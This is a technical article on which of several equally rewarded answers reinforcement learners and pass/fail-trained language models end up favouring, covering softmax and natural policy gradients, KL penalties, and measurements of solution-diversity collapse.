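
Some learners estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. If several actions tie, most numerical software returns the first one listed. A learner with the list A, B, C then always answers A, and listing B first gives the designer the full payoff.

Rounding can override the order of the list. Suppose two routes collect undiscounted rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in opposite orders. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the first total is 0.6000000000000001 and the second is 0.6, so the totals don't tie and the computer picks the first route, wherever it is in the list.

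Policy iteration often keeps the current action unless another is strictly better. If it starts at B, it stays at B, and the order of the list matters only if it starts at C.

A learner can also break ties at random, either once or at every choice. The designer's expected payoff is 0.5 in either case, but if each training run breaks the tie once and keeps the result, half of the trained learners never answer B.

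Initial value estimates also affect the outcome. Suppose the learner always takes the answer with the highest estimate and then moves that estimate halfway towards the reward it received. With initial estimates of 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, it tries B, raises that estimate to 0.75 and never tries A. If all three estimates start at 1.5, each reward is lower than the estimate, so the learner tries all three answers. C's estimate falls to 0.75 after one try, while those of A and B approach 1 from above. The learner therefore alternates between A and B forever, and its policy never converges, although its return does.

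### Natural policy gradient keeps the starting ratio

Most modern learners adjust action probabilities directly, so the starting policy affects which maximiser they reach. Let the starting probabilities be 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C.

An ordinary gradient step moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest. Natural policy gradient rescales this step so that its length reflects the change in the action probabilities instead of the change in the parameters. If the policy has a separate score for every action in every state, the update is

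$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, Q_k(s,a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $Q_k(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy.

In the three-answer example, each step multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, $e^\eta$, then rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1. The ratio of A to B therefore stays at 3 to 1. With $\eta=1$, four steps raise the share of accepted answers from 40% to about 97%. As training continues, the probabilities approach 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

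### Ordinary softmax gradient favours the likelier answer

In the next case, the learner has the same starting policy but follows the ordinary gradient. The result derived below is not a published theorem. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow.

The learner has one score $\theta_a$ per answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: $\pi_a=e^{\theta_a}/\sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. The expected reward is $Z=\pi_A+\pi_B$. Differentiating it gives the speed of each score,

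$$\frac{d\theta_A}{dt}=\pi_A(1-Z),\qquad \frac{d\theta_B}{dt}=\pi_B(1-Z),\qquad \frac{d\theta_C}{dt}=-\pi_C Z.$$

*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) starts from the same kind of equation, with an extra regularisation term.

Dividing the first speed by the second removes the time and the common factor $1-Z$:

$$\frac{d\theta_A}{d\theta_B}=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}=\frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_B}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{-\theta_A}\,d\theta_A=e^{-\theta_B}\,d\theta_B.$$

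Integrating both sides shows that $e^{-\theta_A}-e^{-\theta_B}$ stays constant during training. If the starting scores are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, it equals $1/0.3-1/0.1\approx-6.67$. Adding the same constant to every score would rescale this number but leave the probabilities unchanged.

The three speeds also add up to zero, because $(1-Z)Z-(1-Z)Z=0$. The sum of the scores is therefore constant, and the product $e^{\theta_A}e^{\theta_B}e^{\theta_C}$ stays at $0.3\times0.1\times0.6=0.018$.

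As training approaches the maximum, C's probability goes to zero. Since A's score always exceeds B's and the sum is fixed, A's score must grow without limit. Then $e^{-\theta_A}$ goes to zero, so $e^{-\theta_B}$ approaches 6.67 and $e^{\theta_B}$ approaches 0.15. B's score levels off only slightly above its starting value while A's keeps growing, so A's probability approaches 1.

The two conserved quantities also determine the split at any point along the way:

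| Accepted answers | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.387 | 0.113 | 0.500 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 8 |
| 97% | 0.906 | 0.064 | 0.030 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.950 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 74 |

B's probability rises at first, to about 0.125 when roughly 70% of answers are accepted, so someone watching only early training could conclude that both accepted answers are gaining. It later falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the share of answers rejected, so cutting B's probability tenfold requires cutting rejected answers a hundredfold. A learner that stops when 97% of answers are accepted is still some way from the limit.

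The nearest published result is a theorem by Lochab and colleagues about group relative policy optimisation, which compares the reward of each sampled answer with the average for a batch of answers to the same question. They prove that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities. The equations above have the same property, since $\theta_A-\theta_B$ grows at the rate $(1-Z)(\pi_A-\pi_B)$. In a toy problem with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues found that the answer that was most likely at the start came to dominate.

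They also started the correct answers at equal probabilities, and an arbitrary one won. Exact gradient flow would have kept the probabilities equal, but an equal split is unstable because the gradient amplifies any lead an answer gains by chance during sampling.

Convergence proofs for softmax gradients usually give little information about ties. *Small steps no more* (2025) assumes that no two actions have the same reward, and *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) assumes a unique best action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) allows several best actions, but its proof tracks only their total probability.

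The 2020 paper also shows by example how long a starting preference can last when only one action, the first of three, is optimal. If the actions start with probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the learner gets close to the best action within 100 iterations. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it moves towards an inferior action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to get away. Starting probabilities can therefore matter to a designer with a limited training budget, even without an exact tie.

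The preference for A comes from combining ordinary gradients with softmax scores. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, treat the way parameters become probabilities as a design choice, because softmax can make learning exponentially slow. One alternative makes each probability proportional to the square of a parameter $w_a$. In the three-answer example, ordinary gradient flow then changes $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio of A's probability to B's stays at 3 to 1, as under natural policy gradient.

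### A theorem for problems with several states

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, identify the maximiser that natural policy gradient reaches in a general finite process. They analyse the version with infinitely small steps, the Kakade gradient flow, and measure how far a policy $\pi$ is from the starting policy $\pi_0$ by

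$$D_K(\pi,\pi_0)=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is again the share of discounted time spent in state $s$. They prove that the flow converges to the maximiser with the smallest $D_K(\pi,\pi_0)$, the projection of the starting policy onto the maximiser set. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a separate probability for every action in every state, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. In addition, every policy of that kind must visit every state.

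The proof uses the fact that training for time $t$ produces exactly the policy that maximises the regularised objective $R(\pi)-D_K(\pi,\pi_0)/t$, where $R$ is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Training for longer is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty for leaving the starting policy. The limit then follows from the same comparison as in Zeng and colleagues' lemma on vanishing entropy, with closeness to the starting policy in place of entropy.

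In the three-answer example the correspondence gives

$$\pi_A(t)=\frac{0.3\,e^t}{0.4\,e^t+0.6},$$

and B's probability is a third of this. The theorem therefore predicts the policy throughout training as well as in the limit. Accepted answers reach 97% at $t\approx3.9$. Müller and Cayci also prove that projecting a single distribution onto a set of permitted answers just rescales their probabilities, which again gives 0.75 and 0.25.

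With several states, the limit is usually not a state-by-state rescaling. Suppose the learner first picks an easy or a hard topic, then one of ten answers. Nine answers are accepted on the easy topic and one on the hard topic. An accepted answer earns 1, and every choice starts uniform. Both topics allow the maximum return, but giving only accepted answers requires much less change on the easy one. Minimising $D_K$ gives odds of $9^\gamma$ to 1 in favour of the easy topic, or about 88% to 12% at $\gamma=0.9$. The learner comes to prefer the easy topic early in training, when the hard topic still earns less, and keeps that preference after mastering both.

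Step size matters in this example, although it made no difference with a single state. The learner ends up choosing the easy topic 91% of the time with $\eta=1$ and 99.9% of the time with $\eta=10$. With a large step size, the initial difference in returns changes the policy a lot in the first step, and by the next step the difference has almost gone.

Müller and Cayci call the limit a generalised maximum-entropy policy. From a uniform start, it is the optimal policy with the most entropy when each state is weighted by the time spent there, which the vanishing-entropy lemma also selects. Other papers, and a later theorem by Müller and Cayci, use "maximum entropy" for the policy that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each state. The two policies are the same if there is only one state, but they differ in the topic example, where the uniform policy would choose each topic half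 the time.

The theorem does not cover states that the learner cannot reach. If each state has its own scores, the gradient for an unreachable state's scores is zero, because it is proportional to the time spent in that state, so the policy there stays exactly as it started.

### Actor-critic stays within a fixed distance

In practice, learners have to estimate action values from experience. In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates these values and an actor adjusts the policy. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, study a simple version that learns from one uninterrupted run, with no entropy bonus or forced exploration. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, and that some optimal policy can get from any state to any other. The learner starts by choosing actions uniformly at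 random.

Let $\bar\pi$ be the policy that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each state. Hu and colleagues prove that with high probability, every policy along the way satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)\ \le\ \ln k+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and the divergence is an average over the states that $\bar\pi$ visits. If the learner dropped an optimal action altogether, the divergence would be infinite, so the bound rules this out. Müller and Cayci cite the bound as growing with the number of iterations, apparently reading $k$ as an iteration count, but in the original it stays fixed throughout training.

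For a designer, however, the bound is weak. With three answers and $\gamma=0.5$, it guarantees the less likely accepted answer a probability of only about 1 in 100,000. At $\gamma=0.9$ the guarantee falls to about $4\times10^{-89}$. The bound also doesn't identify the limiting policy. It is mainly useful for exploration, since it lets Hu and colleagues prove that the learner gets close to the maximum return without added randomness. The number of samples they need for an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{16}$.

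### Mirror descent and decaying regularisation

Policy mirror descent is a family of methods in which the learner, at each step, maximises its estimated return minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy. The methods differ in how they measure that distance. KL divergence gives natural policy gradient, and squared distance gives projected Q-ascent, which adds $\eta$ times the action values to the probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid distribution.

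In the three-answer example, projected Q-ascent adds the same amount to the probabilities of A and B, and the correction then subtracts the same amount from both. The difference between them therefore stays at 0.2, whereas natural policy gradient preserves their ratio. Projected Q-ascent ends at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and with $\eta=1$ it gets there in one step.

Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, prove that for a broad class of distance measures, the policy converges to a single maximiser with any constant step size and exact action values. Convergence of the return alone does not guarantee this when several policies tie. The theorem does not identify which maximiser the policy reaches, so a designer still needs a calculation like the one above to find it.

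Adding a regulariser and gradually removing it can make the final policy independent of the starting policy. One such method is Li, Zhao and Lan's homotopic policy mirror descent, which according to Li and Wei converges to the maximum-entropy maximiser. In the three-answer example, that maximiser gives each accepted answer probability 0.5. With some distance measures, the policy being trained reaches the set of maximisers after finitely many steps and may then keep moving within it. A designer who stops training as soon as the return levels off could therefore get a policy other than the maximum-entropy maximiser.

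The speed of the decay also matters. Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, study a control problem that ends when the process leaves a given region. They prove that if the set of actions is discrete and the decay schedule is suitable, the learner approaches the unregularised optimum at a rate of $1/S$, where $S$ is the training time.

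The schedule for the entropy weight affects how the learner splits a tie. In the three-answer example, adding entropy with weight $\tau_s$ at time $s$ to the natural-gradient flow shrinks the log-ratio of A to B at the rate $\tau_s$. If $\tau_s=1/(1+s)$, the total weight over time is infinite and the split becomes even. If $\tau_s=1/(1+s)^2$, the total is 1, so the log-ratio shrinks only by a factor of $e$, and the learner ends at about 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The expected reward approaches 1 under both schedules.

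### Shared parameters can reverse the prediction

Except in the actor-critic result, which uses linear features, each answer so far has had its own score. A neural network shares parameters among many actions and states, so raising one score changes others.

A single shared parameter is enough to reverse the outcome. Suppose the starting policy is the same, but training can change only one number, $u$, which starts at 0. The scores are $\ln 0.3+u$ for A, $\ln 0.1+2u$ for B and $\ln 0.6$ for C. Raising $u$ always increases the expected reward, so ordinary and natural gradient ascent both raise $u$ without limit. The ratio of B's probability to A's is $e^u/3$, so B's probability tends to 1, even though B started out less likely than A. When 97% of answers are accepted, B has 78% of the probability and A has 19%.

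With shared parameters, a learner may not even reach the maximum. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) constructs a problem in which the scores are linear functions of two parameters. From some starting points, the best action's probability never exceeds 5% of another action's probability during training.

An explicit regulariser helps if the features are rich enough. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) prove in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* that, for policies whose scores are linear in given features, gradient flow with a fixed entropy weight converges exponentially fast to the unique optimum of the regularised problem. Their main assumption is that the features can represent the action values of every policy, up to a constant in each state. The theorem does not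 cover the one-parameter example, where the features are 1, 2 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0, because no multiple of the features plus a constant equals those values.

### What a predicted selection rule is worth

The designer wants B, so the payoff is B's final probability. Under the idealised conditions above, with one score or probability per answer, this probability is 0.25 for natural policy gradient, 0 for ordinary softmax gradient, 0.4 for projected Q-ascent and 0.5 for the homotopic method. A designer can use one of these numbers in place of the pessimistic value of 0 only if the deployed algorithm meets the assumptions used to derive that number.

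Changing the optimiser can invalidate a prediction. Suppose a learner computes ordinary softmax gradients but moves every score by the same small amount in the direction of its gradient, which is roughly what the Adam optimiser does when gradients are steady. The scores of A and B then rise together, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 3 to 1, and B's probability ends at 0.25 instead of 0.

How precisely the designer must know the starting policy to predict the result also depends on the algorithm. If A starts with probability 0.201 and B with 0.199, natural policy gradient gives B a final probability just under half, and swapping the starting probabilities raises it to just over half. Under exact softmax gradient flow, the same swap raises B's final probability from 0 to 1. With sampled gradients and a lead this small, which answer wins depends largely on chance.

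A designer who trusts the rule can still influence the outcome without changing the reward. Under natural policy gradient, training the learner beforehand to make B nine times as likely as A raises the final payoff to 0.9. Under softmax gradient flow, B only needs to start out more likely than A, although a small lead takes a long time to grow.

A designer who is unsure of some conditions can take the worst case over the outcomes still possible. For example, if the learner is known to use natural policy gradient with one score per answer, but A may start anywhere from two to four times as likely as B, the payoff in the limit is between 0.20 and 0.33, so the guarantee is 0.20. If the learner might also use ordinary softmax gradients, the guarantee is 0 again.

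## Predicting which accepted answers a language model settles on

Developers often train language models with pass/fail rewards on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The exact predictions of the previous section are not guaranteed to apply here, because a language model shares its parameters among all its answers. But they suggest two possible outcomes of training. The model may keep the accepted answers in the same proportions as the base model, or the most likely accepted answer may displace the others. Both outcomes have theoretical support, and several measurements from 2026 help to choose between them.

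### Why the reward is flat over accepted answers

The expected reward equals $Z$, the total probability that the model puts on accepted answers, regardless of how that probability is divided among them. With $m$ accepted answers, the policies that maximise it form a region with $m-1$ dimensions. For a language model, $m$ is enormous because every rewording of a correct solution counts as a separate answer.

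Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against the average of its batch, does not fix this. All accepted answers in a batch get the same score, and if the whole batch passes, that score is zero. An accepted answer with a probability of 1% has about a 7.7% chance of appearing in a batch of eight, and training can't reinforce it in batches where it doesn't appear.

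### The filtered model

A KL penalty removes the tie. With weight $\beta$ on the divergence from the base model $a$, the learner maximises

$$J_\beta(q)=Z_q-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a).$$

The best distribution is the base model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{N_\beta},$$

where $N_\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log N_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)$. The second term is largest, at zero, only when $q=p_\beta$.

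With a pass/fail reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling. In Dymetman's five-answer example, the base model passes half the time. The optimum passes 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 88% at $\beta=0.5$, and it almost never fails at $\beta=0.1$. The accepted answers keep the base model's proportions, 20 : 44 : 36, at every $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the optimum tends to the filtered model, which gives them probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

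The same $\beta$ produces different pass rates for different base models. Dymetman calculates that a pass rate of 90% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.455 if it passes half the time. He suggests that designers choose the pass rate they want and calculate $\beta$ from it.

For a small $\beta$, the preference for the filtered model is real but weak. If a distribution $q$ always passes, and $A_1$ is the base model's pass rate, then

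$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{filtered model})+\log(1/A_1).$$

Among policies that always pass, the penalty therefore varies only with distance from the filtered model. A policy that always gives the first answer is at distance $\log 5\approx1.61$, so at $\beta=0.01$ it scores 0.016 less than the filtered model. A policy that gives accepted answers in the same proportions as the filtered model but fails 2% of the time scores even lower. The penalty determines which policy scores higher when pass rates are equal, but a small difference in pass rate can outweigh it.

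### When the model cannot reach the filtered model

This weakness matters if a language model cannot match the filtered model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can easily learn to repeat a single accepted answer, since it only needs to make each next token nearly certain. To match the filtered model, it has to assign the right probabilities at every branching point, which can require computing how likely each branch is to end in an accepted answer. Researchers have proved that for some base models and checkers, no standard language model can do this.

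Dymetman argues that such a model tends to collapse onto a few accepted answers as $\beta$ shrinks. In the five-answer example, he compares two imperfect policies. The first is close to the filtered model but passes only 93% of the time. The second passes 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of cases. The first has the higher penalised score when $\beta$ is above about 0.064, and the second does when $\beta$ is below that. The example shows only how the objective ranks these two policies, and Dymetman calls the predicted collapse a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

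Dymetman's toy experiment demonstrates a collapse. The answers are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the checker accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The trained policy must choose the third token based only on the second, so it cannot represent the filtered model. He used exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise as the cause of the collapse.

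| $1/\beta$ | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 5 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six accepted sequences missing from this table. The same pattern appeared with eight random base models.

The policy's limited form explains only part of this. The policy can pass every time and still produce three different sequences, by picking the first token at random and copying it twice. If it picks 0, 1 and 2 in the base model's proportions for 000, 111 and 222, it is closer to the base model than a policy that only produces 000, so its penalised score is higher at every $\beta$. The limited form therefore explains the loss of the other six sequences, but gradient ascent must cause the final drop from three to one. Dymetman reports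 a related result for a policy that can represent the filtered model. That policy still collapsed under a weak penalty, but much less if it started from the solution for a moderate penalty.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that gradient ascent can also make the best answers very unlikely while the expected reward rises. In their example, the base model gives a best answer at least a sixth of the time. Ordinary softmax gradient ascent first drives this probability close to zero, then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, with or without a KL penalty. It requires intermediate rewards, because with a pass/fail reward on a single question the expected reward is the probability of a best answer, so one cannot fall while the other rises. The result is another reason not to assume that training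 reaches the penalised optimum.

Their remedy is to reset the reference regularly, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent policy instead of from the base model. If the learner solved each stage exactly, every stage would multiply the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor, which would keep the base model's proportions. Each inexact stage may change the proportions slightly, and after a reset the penalty no longer counteracts the earlier changes.

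### A theorem that predicts the filtered model without a penalty

Some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model even without the penalty. According to their theorem, policy gradient with a pass/fail reward converges to the reward-maximising policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, among those the model can represent.

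The proof treats training as two alternating projections. The first discards the rejected answers from the current policy $\pi_t$ and rescales the rest, which gives the closest distribution that always passes:

$$q_t=\arg\min_{q\,:\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]=1}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

The second fits the model to that target:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\pi).$$

In the previous section's example, answers A, B and C start with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and only C fails. A model that can represent any distribution reaches the filtered model after one round. Natural policy gradient converges to the same model, but ordinary softmax gradient takes A's probability to 1.

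The two results differ because a gradient step moves the policy only part of the way to the target, and the next step uses a new target. With a step size of 1, the first step raises A's score by 0.18 and B's by 0.06, so the ratio of A to B grows from 3 to about 3.4. Later steps would correct this if the target stayed fixed, but the algorithm recomputes the target from the new policy, and the new target gives A 77%. Each step moves the target a little further towards A.

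Shenfeld and colleagues allow for an incomplete second projection, as long as the errors over all of training have a finite sum. When the model can represent any distribution, the error at each step is at least the share of answers that still fail. In the three-answer example, ordinary softmax gradient leaves that share roughly proportional to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so the condition isn't met and the prediction is wrong. Natural policy gradient reduces the share exponentially, so its errors have a finite sum and the prediction is correct.

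The theorem also assumes that the possible policies form an exponential family, which is not true of neural networks in general. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model behaves more like the projections or the softmax calculation.

### What the forgetting experiments measured

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why reinforcement learning damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given answers. In their controlled test, ParityMNIST, a network is given an image of a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a 4. They first trained a small network on this task and on recognising clothes, then trained it further on parity alone and measured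 how much accuracy it lost on clothes.

Supervised fine-tuning used one arbitrary choice from the many correct labellings, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct parity, so the model could settle on any correct labelling. It forgot less about clothes than the supervised model did at equal accuracy on parity. The forgetting from both methods followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the base model on the parity task, and a quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96. Fits based on how far the network's weights had moved had an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58.

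They also fine-tuned a network on labels drawn from the correct distribution closest to the base model, which for this task is the filtered model. This network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. The result supports their claim that distance from the base model matters more than the training method. It also suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the nearest maximiser, even in a small network they could train to convergence.

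The language-model experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and another experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a pass/fail reward with no KL penalty, and they improved performance on the new task with little loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning caused much larger losses. The fit between forgetting and KL divergence was looser for language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

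To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the science task:

| Objective | Source of training answers | Uses wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the current model | yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the current model | no |
| Supervised fine-tuning | outside | no |
| SimPO | outside | yes |

Models trained with the two objectives that use the model's own answers stayed closer to the base model and forgot less, whether or not the objective used wrong answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found that removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when training Llama models to follow instructions.

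These comparisons show that reinforcement learning ends closer to the base model than imitation of outside answers does, but not that it ends at the closest maximiser. In the five-answer example, the divergence from the base model is 0.69 for the filtered model, 1.51 for a policy that always gives the base model's most probable accepted answer, and 6.91 for a policy that imitates an outside answer with a base-model probability of 0.001. A learner can therefore lose all its variety and still end closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does.

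### Counting distinct solutions

A more direct test compares how the accepted answers split before and after training. The split on each question would stay the same if the model moved to its filtered version, but variety would disappear if the model settled on the most likely accepted answer.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark for this purpose, ModeBench. It has five kinds of problem, including graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and Python programming, and its checkers report both whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents. Rewording therefore does not count as variety. The main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same question represent different solutions. For the split of 0.75 and 0.25 in the three-answer example it is 0.375, and for a model that always gives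 the same solution it is 0.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on all five kinds of problem. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the model could solve 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. The measure covers only questions with enough correct answers, so the set of questions may change as the model improves. Even so, the softmax account predicts such a consistent fall, which is hard to reconcile with a model that keeps its original proportions.

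Their experiments with a KL penalty, on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, support the same conclusion. A larger $\beta$ preserved more variety but reduced the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts. At the exact optimum, $\beta$ would affect only the pass rate, because the accepted answers have the same proportions at every $\beta$. Since variety did depend on $\beta$, training had not reached that optimum. The penalty usefully slowed the concentration but did not lead training to the filtered model.

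d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven large hosted models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All had fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem, on problems with up to 355 solutions. (The effective number is the number of equally common solutions that would give the same variety.) On 128 of the harder graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly all 1,024 times, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts per problem left most solutions unseen.

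The hosted models show how narrow deployed systems can be, but d'Aliberti and colleagues could not compare these models with their base versions, so the narrowness may come from pretraining or some other stage. The evidence that pass/fail training reduces variety comes from much smaller models that the researchers trained themselves.

### Lost solutions are often still available

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for where in an answer variety disappears. They used the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9, to reach a target, such as 24. A program can list all the solutions and group them into families by their first number and operation.

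| Training run | Correct at first attempt | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older relative of GRPO. In the PPO run, the share of solutions found also fell from 56.4% to 28.6% on the 58 problems that the model could solve at both steps, so failures on harder problems do not explain the whole loss.

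Most of the change happened at the start of the answer. Zhou and Li scored the same valid solutions under an early and a late version of the PPO-trained model. The late version gave them much lower probability, and the drop per token was 16 times as large before the first operation as after it. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation of a chosen family of solutions as a hint, the late model completed a valid solution from that family 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. For 28 families that had never appeared in 320 attempts, the success rate with a hint was 53%, about the same as earlier in training.

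The model therefore rarely began these solutions after training, but it could still finish them. A designer who sees no answers of a certain kind in hundreds of samples cannot conclude that the model has lost the ability to produce them.

Narrowing also depends on the earlier stages of training. Zhou and Li examined the OLMo-3 7B series, in which supervised fine-tuning and preference training come before reinforcement learning. Across the series, first-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, while the variety of first calculations hardly changed. The softmax calculation does not explain why some models keep their variety, so a designer cannot rely on it to predict how much variety a given model will lose.

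### The split keeps changing after the reward levels off

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between the fifth pass and the last, the chance of a correct first answer rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In the softmax calculation too, the ratio between two accepted answers changes fastest, relative to the remaining gain in reward, when the pass rate is already high.

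The second figure is only an indirect measure of variety, because a model that always passes would score 100% however narrow its answers. When the figure falls, the model is failing every attempt at some test problems it could solve before, perhaps because the approach it now uses most does not work on them and it no longer tries others. But the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts.

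Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out that most updates can barely raise the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, because a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, this share rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. To limit narrowing, a designer can also stop training when accuracy on unseen problems levels off.

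### Specifying the split directly

The designer can also put the preferred split into the objective. Lochab and colleagues propose an even split over all accepted answers. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

$$\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q),$$

where $q$ is the model's distribution over accepted answers, $u$ is the uniform one, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the preference. In practice, UCPO takes the credit that GRPO would share equally among the accepted answers in a batch and gives more of it to the less likely ones. The total stays the same.

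They justify the even split with a worst-case argument. Suppose there are three accepted answers and a change in circumstances rules one out. A model that always gives the same answer may then never give an answer that works, while a model that splits evenly still does so two thirds of the time.

Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO without a KL penalty on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average success rates in percent, where success means at least one correct answer.

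| Model | First attempt, GRPO / UCPO | 64 attempts, GRPO / UCPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 39.7 | 74.8 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 47.6 | 79.7 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 33.9 | 68.4 / 73.2 |

The smallest model lost about two points on the first attempt, and the other two lost almost nothing. A measure of how many equations differ between correct solutions rose from 0.182 to 0.215 on average, so the gains seem to reflect more varied solutions.

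An ordinary entropy bonus had smaller and less consistent effects. It spreads probability over all answers, including rejected ones. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the optimal policy makes each accepted answer about 22,000 times as likely as each rejected one. But if rejected answers outnumber accepted ones by more than 22,000 to one, as they easily can when answers are long texts, most of the model's answers will still be rejected.

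UCPO has two limitations. Its target is uniform over texts, so a solution with a thousand possible wordings should get a thousand times the probability of a solution with only one. It also can reweight only the answers that appear in a batch. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid both problems with Re:Max, a replay method that stores one example of each distinct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. On ModeBench, Re:Max did better than UCPO and the other methods they compared in both correctness and variety. However, replay needs a checker that can tell solutions apart, and it cannot restore a solution the model never found.

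### What a KL penalty passes on

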